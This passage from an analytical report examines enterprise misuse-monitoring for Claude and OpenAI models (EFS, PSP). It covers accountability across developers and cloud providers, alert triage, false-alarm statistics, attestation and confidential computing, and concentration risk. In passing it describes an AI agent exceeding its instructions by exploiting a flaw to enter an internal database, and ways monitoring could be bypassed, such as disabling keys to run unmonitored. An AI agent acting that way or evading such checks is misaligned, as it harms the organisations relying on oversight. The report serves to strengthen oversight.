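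CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. For each task within a layer, it names one party as accountable and describes the others as responsible, supporting or not involved. In usual management terms, the accountable party answers for the result, while a responsible party does the work. On Bedrock, for example, AWS provides the platform and Anthropic provides the model, while on Claude Platform, Anthropic provides both.

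The framework is a useful checklist, but the companies that might take on these duties belong to CoSAI, the group that divided them. Its members include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety*. CoSAI published the framework in May, three months before Anthropic announced EFS, and did not consider a monitor that three parties operate together. It noted at the time that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI.

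CoSAI does not follow its own rule consistently either. Its summary of managed platforms such as Bedrock labels the customer's role in several layers "Shared", which CoSAI defines as separate obligations that complement each other. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) is stricter and rules out "shared" as a final answer. The stricter approach is better for a contract, because a shared duty is the easiest kind to neglect.

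### Updating a detector

Suppose attackers find a way to hide malware development from the EFS monitoring software, and Anthropic writes an improved version. On Claude Platform, Anthropic can presumably install it directly, so it is clearly accountable. On Bedrock, AWS runs the software and may want to spend two weeks testing the update first. If an attack succeeds during that time, Anthropic can point out that the update was ready, and AWS can respond that Anthropic wrote the old version.

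CoSAI assigns accountability for the detector differently depending on how it is classified. The developer is accountable for a model safety system, with no customer involvement, while the customer is accountable for usage monitoring, with the other companies only supporting it. EFS monitoring fits both descriptions. Making the customer accountable would be unreasonable because the customer can't inspect or change the detection rules.

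Dividing up the work of updating solves most of the problem. Anthropic should be responsible for writing and testing each version, and the cloud provider for installing it within an agreed number of days. The customer should then check which version scanned its log. Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor AWS's Bedrock documentation sets a deadline for installing updates, so until a contract sets one, nobody is clearly responsible for delays. The customer should also ask who can reverse an update that sends its security team too many false alarms.

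### Revoking stolen credentials

CoSAI makes the customer accountable for managing identities and access and the cloud provider responsible for the tools, with no role for the developer. This works well on a cloud-operated route such as Google's, where customers control access to Claude with the same roles as for other Google services and, according to Google Cloud, have no separate API keys to manage. The bank's administrator can therefore disable a stolen identity. But that identity may also give access to other Google services, so the team has to check those for damage too.

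Anthropic issues the keys on Claude Platform, so the developer is involved. On Claude Platform on AWS, customers create and manage keys in the AWS console, and keys from Anthropic's console do not work. An employee responding to a stolen key needs to know which console to open. AWS also offers temporary keys that expire within 12 hours, which limits how long a thief can use one. Anthropic's usual spending limits were not available on Claude Platform on AWS in July, so a customer needs a separate AWS billing alert to notice heavy use by a thief.

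If the customer doesn't respond to an alert, a thief may be able to keep using a stolen key. Under EFS, Anthropic may receive an alert about the key, but it cannot read the transcripts to see what the thief is doing. AWS and Google both reserve the right to suspend a customer that fails to deal with abuse, but neither promises to stop a thief within a set time. A customer without staff on duty overnight should therefore agree in advance which company may disable a key without the customer's approval, and accept that a false alarm could then shut down a working application.

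### Telling a regulator about a breach

The customer usually has the legal duty to report incidents to its regulator. Under the GDPR, for example, a company must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A data processor must tell the company about a breach without undue delay. CoSAI divides the work similarly, with the customer planning for incidents and the platform provider sending notice of incidents on its platform.

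On Claude Platform, Anthropic is the processor and would have to notify the customer of a breach in its systems. The duties are harder to trace on Bedrock, where AWS, not Anthropic, is the bank's processor. If Anthropic discovered that a flaw in its monitoring software had let an outsider copy customers' logs, AWS might not know about the flaw until Anthropic reported it, and Anthropic might not know which banks the breach had affected.

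CoSAI expects developers to publish information about vulnerabilities in their models, but this does not oblige Anthropic to warn a particular bank by a set time. Anthropic's contract with AWS may contain such a duty, but the bank is not a party to it and may be unable to enforce it. The bank can ask AWS to promise notice within, say, 24 hours of learning about a flaw from Anthropic, and ask Anthropic to promise to alert AWS just as quickly. It should also keep its own record of which routes and models handle personal data, because neither supplier can tell the regulator whose information was in the prompts.

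## Handling alerts when the customer is the reviewer

Under EFS or PSP, the developer cannot read a flagged conversation, so it relies on the customer's staff to find out what happened and stop any harm. The closest public guide to this work is AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications*, which explains how to answer an ordinary abuse report from AWS in four steps: acknowledge the report, investigate, act and report back. These steps also suit a Safety Case, with some additions.

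### From alert to closure

Suppose a bank receives a Safety Case on a Friday evening that lists six transcripts as possible cyber misuse. If the case arrives as a file in a storage bucket, it may go unnoticed until Monday unless the bank has connected the bucket to its ticket system. The ticket should go to a named person on duty. According to Abdullahi, customers on Claude Platform should review the transcripts and respond within seven calendar days. The article doesn't specify whether the period starts when the software creates the case or when somebody opens it, so the bank should count from creation.

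Seven days is a reasonable deadline for a written reply but far too long for stopping a thief. The bank needs shorter deadlines of its own, such as one hour when a key may have been stolen and one working day for any other alert.

The reviewer then looks up the six identifiers in the bank's readable records, since the staff may be unable to open the protected log. These records may not exist on Bedrock, because AWS leaves logging off by default. The reviewer should also read what came before and after the flagged exchanges. AWS includes only a small sample of prompts in its abuse reports and advises customers to look for a wider pattern. EFS does not cover code-execution containers, the isolated environments where Claude runs programs, so a transcript might show a plan to scan a network while the results are missing from the log.

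Next, the reviewer identifies the key, the application and the employee behind the requests, and checks whether the times and network addresses are normal. Phoning the employee is better than sending a message, because a thief may be reading the employee's messages. If the employee also uses Claude Enterprise, the reviewer can retrieve their logins and chat conversations through Anthropic's Compliance API and see whether they asked related questions there.

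The same six transcripts could come from a tester the bank hired to attack its own systems, from a thief, or from an agent that exceeded its instructions. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database. The bank would then have to remove an intruder even though no employee had done anything wrong.

If theft is plausible, the bank should disable the API key before it finishes investigating. Applications that use the key will stop working until someone replaces it. The responder must take care not to disable the encryption key by mistake, because the monitoring software would then be unable to read the log during the incident.

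Anthropic's *Release notes* list two other containment tools, both added in beta on 5 November 2026. The first lets a company list up to 1,000 network addresses or ranges, and covered services refuse requests from anywhere else. This makes a leaked key much less useful to an outsider, but does not stop a thief who is already inside the company's network. The second lets an administrator sign a Claude Enterprise user out everywhere at once.

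If an agent misbehaves, the bank should stop it and then change every password and access token it could have obtained. Disabling the agent's Claude key does not protect the systems it has already entered.

The reviewer can now record a decision: deliberate misuse, theft, agent error, authorised work or "cannot tell". Without the last option, reviewers may close doubtful cases as harmless. A second person should confirm any finding of authorised work, since that finding ends the investigation.

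The bank then reports back to AWS, which asks for the findings and any fixes. If the customer believes no violation occurred, AWS asks it to explain why and, where possible, to include example prompts and the business purpose. A law firm that complied fully could hand over the text it had tried to keep from its suppliers. It could first offer less revealing facts, such as the tester's role and the dates of the authorised test.

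It is also unclear who should receive the reply on Bedrock. Abdullahi describes reports to Anthropic, but AWS operates the safeguards there, so the bank should settle who receives the reply before its first case.

### Keeping the evidence

If the bank deletes files as soon as the 30-day minimum has passed, it may delete evidence before an investigation ends. Suppose the software detects a pattern whose first request is 26 days old, and the bank takes seven days to respond. By then the first request is 33 days old, and the bank has deleted it.

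The reviewer should therefore copy the Safety Case, the readable transcripts and the relevant audit records to separate storage as soon as the case opens, and add the reasons for the decision later. The bank should also keep the protected originals and the encryption key, which may help to show that nobody altered the readable copies. The Stack reported in September that customers would store EFS data under their own retention policies, so they should be able to keep it longer than 30 days.

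Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes how the company keeps severely harmful content in its own storage past the normal deletion date if it is needed for an investigation, and records this in a feed the customer can see. Under EFS the customer would normally hold the only copy, so nobody else could preserve it. The customer should limit who can open the preserved files and set a date to reconsider keeping them, since they will include some of its most sensitive conversations.

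### How many alerts are real

Because serious misuse is rare, most of a detector's alerts could be false even if it wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand.

If a company has one million sessions a month and 10 are harmful, a detector that catches 80% of harmful sessions will flag 8 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions, it will add about 1,000 false alerts. The table shows the results at 20 minutes per alert for this detector and for one with a tenth of the false-alarm rate.

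| | False-alarm rate of 0.1% | False-alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 8 | 8 |
| False alerts | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| Review time each month | 336 hours | 36 hours |
| Harmful sessions missed | 2 | 2 |

In the first case, the company would need about 78 hours of review a week, or two full-time analysts. They would see 125 false alerts for every real one, and might start to dismiss alerts without reading them properly. In the second case, one analyst could do the review in about a day a week. Half the alerts would be real only if the detector flagged about one harmless session in 125,000.

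The share of alerts that are real depends as much on the amount of misuse as on the quality of the detector. If 100 of the million sessions were harmful, the first detector would catch 80, and 7.4% of its alerts would be real, the same share as the better detector achieves with 10 harmful sessions. Alerts would therefore be more useful to a company under sustained attack than to one that attackers have left alone.

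A quick first check can save time. Suppose an analyst spends two minutes on each of the 1,008 alerts, correctly dismisses 90% of the false ones, and gives the rest a full review. Total review time falls from 336 hours to about 70. But if the analyst also wrongly dismisses two of the eight real alerts, the company will find only six of the ten harmful sessions.

These figures are illustrative because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the actual rates. EFS may also produce fewer alerts than in this example, since one Safety Case can cover several transcripts, though each case would then take longer to review. A customer can measure what share of alerts are real by recording its decisions for a few months, but it can't use that record to measure how much misuse the detector missed.

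### What the customer knows and what the developer loses

The customer's staff have two advantages over outside reviewers. They may already have permission to read the material, and they know what legitimate work looks like in their organisation. Suppose a vaccine laboratory receives an alert about questions on how a virus enters human cells. A colleague might recognise the project within minutes, while an outsider would have to ask for the project plan and might still be unsure.

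In its September announcement, Anthropic credits human reviewers with "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". The customer's own staff are well placed to do this when alerts involve privileged documents or are routine false alarms. They are at a disadvantage with unfamiliar attacks, because a bank's analyst may be seeing a technique for the first time when Anthropic's investigators have already seen it in several other cases.

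The developer also loses a way to confirm patterns across customers. If a thief uses keys stolen from five companies, Anthropic might receive five alerts of the same type within a week. It could suspect a connection, but would have to ask all five companies what they found, and some may take a week to reply or refuse to share details. Companies could agree in advance to share the network addresses and techniques they find, but not the prompts.

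False alarms may also be harder to reduce. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic does not use the EFS data to train its classifiers, so it cannot train them on the alerts that customers clear as false. It can presumably still learn from the decisions customers report, if those are accurate.

### When the reviewer has a conflict of interest

An investigator at the developer can be wrong but usually has no personal stake in what a bank's employee did, while the bank's own reviewer might. For example, an administrator could receive an alert about their own key. A manager might call a case authorised because an honest finding would delay a project, or a security team might excuse its own careless testing. The company could also fear that it would lose access to the model if it admitted misuse.

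Some of these conflicts are fairly easy to manage:

- The system can send each case to two departments, such as security and internal audit, so that one person cannot hide it.
- Nobody should be able to close a case about their own credentials or their own team.
- Internal audit can reopen a random sample of closed cases each month and check the decisions against the transcripts.
- A small company without separate departments could ask an outside lawyer to review cases that involve its owners or administrators.

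None of this helps if the company's leaders are responsible for the misuse. A firm that sells hacking services could set up EFS properly, receive accurate alerts and report every one as authorised testing. Anthropic would still have its own alerts and could notice that the explanations were suspiciously similar, but it could not read the transcripts to disprove them. Its main protection is to decide carefully which companies may use EFS. The September announcement does not discuss reviewers with a conflict of interest, which is a serious omission because the system depends on honest reports.

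### When the customer does not reply or disputes an alert

Jon Turow of Anthropic told Metz that a customer who receives an EFS alert can decide how to respond. Taken with Abdullahi's seven-day limit, this suggests that the customer can choose what to do but must report back. Abdullahi does not describe a penalty for missing the deadline. If a customer does not reply, Anthropic cannot resolve the alert by reading the conversation, so it may have to choose between waiting and restricting the account.

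OpenAI is more explicit that it may act on a PSP signal and that the customer can appeal. But its August announcement sets no deadline for the customer's reply or for OpenAI's decision on an appeal. It also leaves open whether the customer keeps access in the meantime, which matters a great deal to a company whose daily service depends on the model.

OpenAI's general rules, set out in *Transparency and content moderation*, give some idea of what to expect. The factors OpenAI considers include the severity of a violation and any earlier violations. It may tell the customer its reasons but does not promise to. A customer who disagrees can appeal through an OpenAI form, and there are additional routes for actions subject to regulations in the United Kingdom, Australia and Brazil. OpenAI reverses its action if the appeal succeeds, but may act against a customer who misuses the complaints process.

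OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals with violence, that it aims to revoke a user's access immediately once it finds an offence that warrants a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts. It is unclear how this would apply to a company, since thousands of employees may use the model through one account.

A PSP appeal is also difficult because OpenAI's staff cannot use the transcript to confirm that the customer was right. An innocent law firm may therefore have to choose between protecting a client's documents and restoring its own access. The firm should ask OpenAI in advance what evidence it would accept instead of the transcript.

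AWS can suspend access to a single model on Bedrock or to the whole service. The table compares the terms for Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS. The AWS row covers ordinary abuse reports, which may follow different rules from Safety Cases.

| Company and system | Time to reply | If the customer does not reply | If the customer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, EFS on Claude Platform | Seven calendar days, according to Abdullahi | No consequence given by Abdullahi | Customer reports its findings; no appeal process in the September announcement |
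| OpenAI, PSP | No deadline in the August announcement | OpenAI may act on the signal | Customer can appeal and choose to share information |
| AWS, abuse reports on Bedrock | AWS advises acknowledgement within 24 hours; customer estimates the time for its investigation | AWS may suspend access, with no set number of days | Customer explains why no violation occurred |

A customer should ask for the missing rules in its contract, especially a warning before suspension and a deadline for deciding appeals. It could also ask the developer to block only the key it suspects was stolen during the investigation, which would stop a thief without shutting down every application in the company.

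### Who bears the burden of investigation

Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CBINEWS that zero data retention shifts the burden of forensic investigation but does not remove it. Help Net Security similarly told security chiefs at regulated firms that, with EFS, they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue.

Anthropic responds that large companies already have staff who do similar work, and OpenAI presents the arrangement as a way for customers to keep control of their information. Many customers wanted this control, but neither developer has shown that customers have enough staff to handle the alerts. Those staff may also lack the necessary expertise. A bank's experts in insider trading, for example, may know little about malware or biological weapons.

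A large bank can hire the two analysts in the example above. A smaller company might have to pay an outside security firm to read its alerts and transcripts, which would give another supplier access to its clients' data. That could still be worthwhile if the company already trusts the firm with similar records. Otherwise, it would face the notices, contract changes and security checks that EFS was supposed to spare it.

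## Checking that the privacy and security promises hold

A customer that staffs its alert queue well may still not know whether a supplier's employee has read its prompts. When OpenAI previewed PSP, Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CBINEWS that the design was entirely feasible but that the difficulty was verifying it. EFS has the same problem, because much of what both developers promise happens on machines the customer cannot inspect.

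### Four claims and the evidence for them

The table lists the claims that matter most to a customer and the best evidence it can usually get without special hardware.

| Claim | Best evidence | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's staff cannot read the content | An audit report on the supplier's internal controls, plus the access log of the customer's bucket | Whether an employee has used the monitoring software's own permission to read the log |
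| The supplier deletes temporary copies | A contract with a time limit, plus an audit report that covers deletion | Whether a particular copy is gone |
| The customer can revoke the key | The customer's own test | What happened to text that the software decrypted earlier |
| The supplier uses the data only for monitoring | The wording of the contract | What the software does with the text after reading it |

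An access log can't prove who opened a file, because it identifies only the account used. If an engineer borrowed the monitoring software's account to open one of the bank's files, the log entry would be the same as if the software had opened it. The bank can still look for unusual activity, such as ten reads of a file that the software normally reads once.

An audit report covers only certain systems, on a certain date or over a certain period. The usual report for cloud services is SOC 2. A Type 1 report assesses the design of a company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months. A Type 2 report for a period that ended before the EFS beta opened cannot cover the beta, even if it covers the rest of Anthropic's service. Buyers can check whether the report's scope section names the product.

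Contracts can also allow more uses of data than the sales material suggests. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) let the company process personal data to provide and support its services, which it defined to include "insights, reporting, analytics" as well as safety monitoring. OpenAI may have since replaced that version. A customer that wants its PSP log used only for monitoring should check the current wording and, if necessary, add a narrower clause for that log.

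### What a customer-managed key protects

Cloud storage typically encrypts each file with its own data key, then encrypts that data key with the customer's key. When the monitoring software opens a file, the storage service sends the key service a request to decrypt the data key. The key service checks the permission, records the request and returns the decrypted data key. The storage service then decrypts the file and sends the readable text to the software.

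The key therefore protects stored text, but not text in the memory of the model or the monitoring software. It also doesn't protect the temporary copy that exists before the service writes to the bucket, or the alerts sent to the developer.

Even the audit log can be incomplete. A storage service can reduce charges by reusing an unlocked key for many files over a limited time. The log may then contain one entry for hundreds of reads, and reads may continue for a while after the bank disables its key. This reuse may be why Anthropic can take about an hour to lose access to data under a customer's key. A bank that wants a fuller record can turn off key reuse on its own bucket and pay the higher key charges.

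In August, OpenAI argued that its staff could not read a customer's content because they would have no copy of the customer's keys. This does not follow, because OpenAI's software would be able to use the keys, and its engineers write and update that software. One of them could in principle add code that copies the content elsewhere. OpenAI may well have internal controls that would catch this, but the customer cannot see whether they work.

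### How confidential computing and attestation work

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap by processing data in hardware-isolated memory designed to be unreadable to the machine's operator. The processor encrypts this memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data.

Remote attestation lets an outside party check which software is running there before sending it anything secret. For monitoring software like that in EFS or PSP, the process could work as follows:

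1. **Measurement.** As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the program produces a different fingerprint.
2. **Signature.** The customer's system sends the machine a random number. The hardware puts the number and the fingerprint into a report and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the chip maker. The random number proves that the report is new.
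3. **Comparison.** The customer's system checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then compares the fingerprint with the value published for the approved version.
4. **Release of the key.** If everything matches, the key service sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected memory. Otherwise it refuses, and the log stays unreadable.

An engineer who added a line to copy the text would change the fingerprint, and the altered software would never receive the key.

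Developers have their own reason to adopt this, since it can stop the cloud operator from copying their models. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the developer's key is also sent only after attestation succeeds. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are then readable only inside the protected memory. Red Hat adds that the protection has to cover graphics processors (GPUs) as well as the main processor, because large models run on GPUs.

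The added computing time may be modest. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that attests both an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. In a test with Llama-3 8B, a small open model, the prototype increased the GPU's computing time per request by a single-digit percentage. That figure excludes the slowdown from the hardware protection itself, which the researchers measured separately. The result is encouraging, but a frontier model spread over many GPUs could behave differently, so the overhead for OpenAI or Anthropic remains uncertain.

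### What attestation leaves unproven

A fingerprint identifies a program without revealing what the program does. To find out, somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same code always produces exactly the same program.

Publishing all the code would be awkward for a misuse detector, because attackers could study it and learn how to avoid detection. One way round this is to keep the detection rules secret and publish only the surrounding program that controls what goes in and out. Suppose that program can send the developer nothing except one of 20 categories and one of four severities. Each alert then has 80 possible values and carries at most about 6.3 bits of information. Even malicious detection rules would need roughly a thousand alerts to leak 800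 characters at the usual eight bits each, and the customer would surely notice a thousand alerts. (Their timing could carry a little more.)

OpenAI describes its signal as a category and a severity, which would fit such a limit. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same calculation for EFS until the company publishes the fields it receives.

Software updates are harder to deal with, because every update changes the fingerprint. If the bank must examine the code and approve each new version, it could delay an urgent fix. If the key service accepts anything the developer has signed, the bank must trust the developer again. A public, tamper-proof log of every version is a reasonable compromise, because the developer can update quickly but cannot secretly give one customer different software. *OpenPcc* includes logs of this kind.

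The customer also has to trust the chip maker. A flaw in the chip's design or a stolen signing key could let an attacker produce a convincing report for software that is not running in protected memory. Side-channel attacks bypass the encryption and infer secrets from signals such as timing or patterns of memory use.

In 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment in physical attacks that defeated confidential computing features from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. These attacks require access to the machine, which most outsiders lack but the data centre's owner has. Apple reduces this risk in its own system by scanning circuit boards during manufacture and by preventing an attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine. The second defence would be harder to apply to EFS, because each customer's log sits in a known bucket and the monitoring software has to read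 it from there.

### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI is testing Private Inference, a product based on these methods. The company introduced it at its developer conference on 29 September, and on 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). OpenAI calls the product an alpha, meaning a very early version, and has not given a date for general release. It still needs to obtain enough suitable computing capacity.

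Prompts and responses are encrypted in the machine's memory while OpenAI's models process them, but the chip decrypts them to compute, so Faisal's statement that they stay encrypted throughout processing is not strictly accurate. OpenAI promises that its engineers cannot access the text during that time. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* compares the approach with Apple's method of processing Siri requests in the cloud.

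As of 26 November, OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design or named the customers in the trial, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. So outsiders cannot yet tell which chips the design uses, who checks the attestation reports or whether anyone can inspect the code.

OpenAI has also not said publicly where the safety checks run. Classifiers need readable text, so those that check single requests would have to run inside the protected memory with the model, or the text would have to leave that memory. Meta keeps the check inside protected hardware in Private Processing, its system for running AI on WhatsApp messages, where a second model checks the output.

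PSP, which OpenAI offers alongside Private Inference, runs the checks across sessions. In an August post about pacing its model development, OpenAI wrote that its systems "discard the data after analysis" and keep only narrow signals about abuse. This suggests that OpenAI's systems hold the text at least briefly, wherever the customer stores it. If they hold it on ordinary machines, a bank's loan agreement could be processed in sealed hardware and then read outside it an hour later. A bank in the trial should ask whether attestation also covers the PSP software.

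OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse images raises a similar question. If the exception also applies to Private Inference, the sealed environment must have some way to pass an image to staff. Customers would want proof of what else can leave by that route and a count of how often OpenAI uses it.

### Comparable work at Anthropic and the cloud providers

Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security research organisation, have published the *Confidential Inference Paper*, which covers protecting both users' data and the model's weights. It lists the guarantees a service provider would need to supply, including isolated memory and signed proof of which software is running. The paper is a design study, and in its public description of EFS, Anthropic does not say that the monitoring software runs in such an environment. If Anthropic or a cloud provider does run it there, they have good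 reason to tell customers and let them check.

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all rent confidential computing environments, such as AWS's Nitro Enclaves, in which customers can run their own software. A bank could run an open-weight model on suitable hardware and check the attestation report for itself. Renting such an environment does not extend that protection to Claude on Bedrock or Google Cloud, because Claude runs there on machines the bank does not control. AWS's statement that its operators cannot read Bedrock prompts may be true, but a bank that wants evidence beyond that statement should ask whether it can get an attestation report for the service.

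Google also has a system called Private AI Compute, which it announced in November 2025 and built on its own AI chips. It is separate from the Google Cloud service through which companies buy Claude, so its protections do not apply to that service.

### What independent reviewers have found

Meta's Private Processing provides the most useful public evidence, because Meta let outsiders examine it and published the results. The security firm Trail of Bits found several serious weaknesses:

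- Meta did not have reproducible builds. Trail of Bits rated this as high severity, since changing a single instruction might be enough to add a hidden way in, and reviewers working without the matching source code could not expect to find it.
- Attestation reports did not prove that they were recent. An attacker who had physically extracted a key from one machine could have kept using an old report to intercept traffic. Meta fixed this.
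- Meta's servers could give a particular user a distinctive encryption key and so work out who had sent a request. This matters less to a bank, whose account identifies it anyway.

By late 2025, Meta had made some progress on reproducible builds but had not finished. Apple did not have them for its whole system either, though it had published some of the source code and given researchers an environment for testing it. Google had released a summary of an audit by the security firm NCC Group but no source code.

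The Meta review shows why a diagram of a sealed environment isn't enough to establish that it is secure. The second weakness was in the step meant to prove that a report is new, which is evidently easy to get wrong despite being simple to describe. The review also shows that outside scrutiny works, since Meta corrected a flaw that its own engineers had missed or left in place. Private Inference may have avoided these mistakes, but the public description doesn't include enough detail to tell.

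The public evidence that EFS and PSP keep their promises comes from the developers themselves and, for EFS, from customers who helped design it. In its August announcement, OpenAI cited no outside review of PSP. It promised a technical white paper, which is useful but is still the company's own description. A customer should ask both developers for any independent report and treat the systems as unreviewed until it has read one. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CBINEWS that whether designs like PSP meet privacy rules such as the GDPR depends on how they are implemented. A privacy review would examine those details.

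A second review should measure how much misuse the software detects, because a monitor could keep customers' data private and still miss most attacks. Reviewers could plant realistic but harmless imitations of attacks in test logs and count the alerts. If the software caught all 29 imitations in a random sample, the reviewers could conclude with 95% confidence that it would catch at least 90% of attacks of that kind. The result would not extend to methods the reviewers had not thought of.

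Measuring false alarms takes much more data. To show with the same confidence that the software wrongly flags fewer than one harmless session in 10,000, reviewers would need to see no alerts in about 30,000 harmless sessions. A large customer could supply that many from its own traffic, but someone would have to confirm that they were harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI could each pay for a study of this size, and publishing the two rates would reveal little to attackers.

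### An acceptance test

A customer can run its own tests of storage, alerts and revocation before it sends any confidential work. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless standard file that every scanner treats as a virus. The customer should ask Anthropic or OpenAI for an equivalent test event. If there isn't one, the customer should agree on a test script with the developer in advance, because an unannounced simulated attack could get its account suspended.

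1. Set up a separate workspace or project, with its own API key, bucket and encryption key, and put no real data in it. For EFS, use a key on the bucket itself, because nobody can undo attaching a key to Claude Platform.
2. Send an ordinary request that contains a unique random phrase. Confirm that the phrase appears in the application's readable copy and that a new record reaches the bucket, and note how long this takes.
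3. Ask a colleague without permission to open the record. The attempt should fail and leave an entry in the audit log.
4. Send the agreed test event. Find the entries for the monitoring software's read and its use of the key, then wait for the alert. Ask the developer to show exactly what it received and when.
5. Disable the encryption key without deleting it. Send a harmless request every minute for two hours, in case the software does not lose access at once.
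6. Record when the software last managed to decrypt a file, whether new records still reach the bucket, whether the model keeps answering and who receives a warning.
7. Enable the key again and send a second test event. Check whether the software also goes back and scans the records it missed.

The fifth and sixth steps are the most likely to have unexpected results. They show whether an employee with permission to disable the key could use the model unmonitored or shut it down for everyone. The customer should restrict that permission accordingly and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the monitoring software.

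## Measuring dependence on the cloud providers

An acceptance test can show whether each part of EFS or PSP works, but not how many parts would stop together if one supplier failed or withdrew. Concentration risk is the risk that many organisations or functions fail together because they rely on the same few suppliers. A customer can roughly measure its own exposure by listing the functions it needs, naming the supplier of each, and counting how many each company supplies.

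### Counting the functions

The count covers seven functions: computing power, model access, log storage, encryption keys, monitoring, audit records and identity. For each one, the customer should name the company that operates the service, even if another company designed it. A customer-managed key in AWS's key service counts as a dependence on AWS, because the customer cannot use the key when that service is down.

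Suppose a bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock with EFS. It keeps the log in an S3 bucket and the key in AWS's key service, and uses AWS's tools for audit records and permissions. The bank is considering moving to Claude Platform, Anthropic's own service, but would keep the same bucket and key.

| Function | Claude on Bedrock | Claude Platform | What the bank loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
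| Computing power | AWS | Anthropic | The model's answers |
| Model access | AWS | Anthropic | The ability to send requests |
| Log storage | AWS | AWS | New log records, and possibly the model as well |
| Keys | AWS | AWS | The ability to encrypt and decrypt the log |
| Monitoring | AWS | Presumably Anthropic | Alerts about misuse |
| Audit records | AWS | AWS | Evidence of who opened the log |
| Identity | AWS | Anthropic | The ability to prove that a request comes from the bank |

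AWS holds all seven functions on Bedrock. That includes monitoring, as Help Net Security reported. On Claude Platform, AWS holds three functions and Anthropic holds four. If the bank chose Claude Platform on AWS instead, AWS would also check the bank's identity, giving AWS four functions and Anthropic three.

The bank should also count the companies that could stop the service on their own. Anthropic has no entry in the Bedrock column, but it makes the model and can withdraw it, so either AWS or Anthropic could cut off the bank's access to Claude. On Claude Platform, Anthropic could do the same, and so could AWS if Claude stops accepting requests when the bank's bucket is unreachable.

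Anthropic's own suppliers complicate the count further, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power. In April it called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. If the bank's Claude Platform requests run in an AWS data centre, one AWS fault could stop both the model and the log, even though the bank has contracts with two companies. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several services that people had counted on as separate. The bank can ask Anthropic which companies' data centres process its requests.

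A service with a lower count for one supplier can still be less reliable. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If the bank relies on one supplier for everything, it loses the service for those hours. If it needs two suppliers at once, and they fail independently, it loses the service for about 17.5 hours a year.

Dividing the functions prevents any single company from controlling both the service and the evidence about it. If an AWS employee misused the monitoring software's access to the log on Bedrock, the bank would have to look for proof in records that AWS produced.

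### Investments, computing contracts and resale

The count treats Anthropic and the cloud providers as separate companies, but they have close financial ties. Anthropic's prospectus for its November share sale gives the fullest public account of these ties. The table combines prospectus figures reported by Hindustan Times with the figure for Microsoft's investment given in AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

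| Cloud provider | Investment in Anthropic | Further commitment | Share of Anthropic before the sale | Anthropic's minimum spending on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | About 9% | $110 billion through 2036 |
| Google | About $23 billion | $20 billion | At least 6.6% | $114.5 billion through 2033 |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion, announced in November 2025 | None reported | Not reported | $44.9 billion |

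Anthropic must pay minimum amounts totaling $269.4 billion whether or not it uses the computing power. That is about four years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The company also says that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming".

Amazon could increase its stake in Anthropic by converting notes it holds into about another 11% of the company, although an agreement limits its ownership to 12%. Google's limit is 14.99%. These limits offer little protection because each company can waive its own. A stronger protection is that Amazon and Google receive non-voting shares, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The cloud providers' influence therefore comes mainly from computing contracts and sales.

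The three clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported a Reuters estimate that the fee averaged about 16 cents per dollar of sales in 2025. At that rate, if a bank spent $1 million on Claude through Bedrock, AWS would keep about $160,000 and pass on about $840,000 to Anthropic, which would then owe part of that to AWS for computing.

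These ties give AWS good commercial reasons to keep Claude available. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own models. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could favour their own models, and that conflicts of interest could "adversely affect our access to compute". If computing power ran short, a cloud provider would have to choose whether to prioritise its own model, its partner's model or its other customers.

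OpenAI has similar ties, according to the companies' announcements. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The following month, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with AWS. In February 2026 it agreed to expand that contract by $100 billion, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions. OpenAI also rents computing power from Google. A bank that switches from Anthropic to OpenAI may therefore still depend on the same cloud providers, and Amazon has a financial interest in both developers.

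### How large the three clouds are

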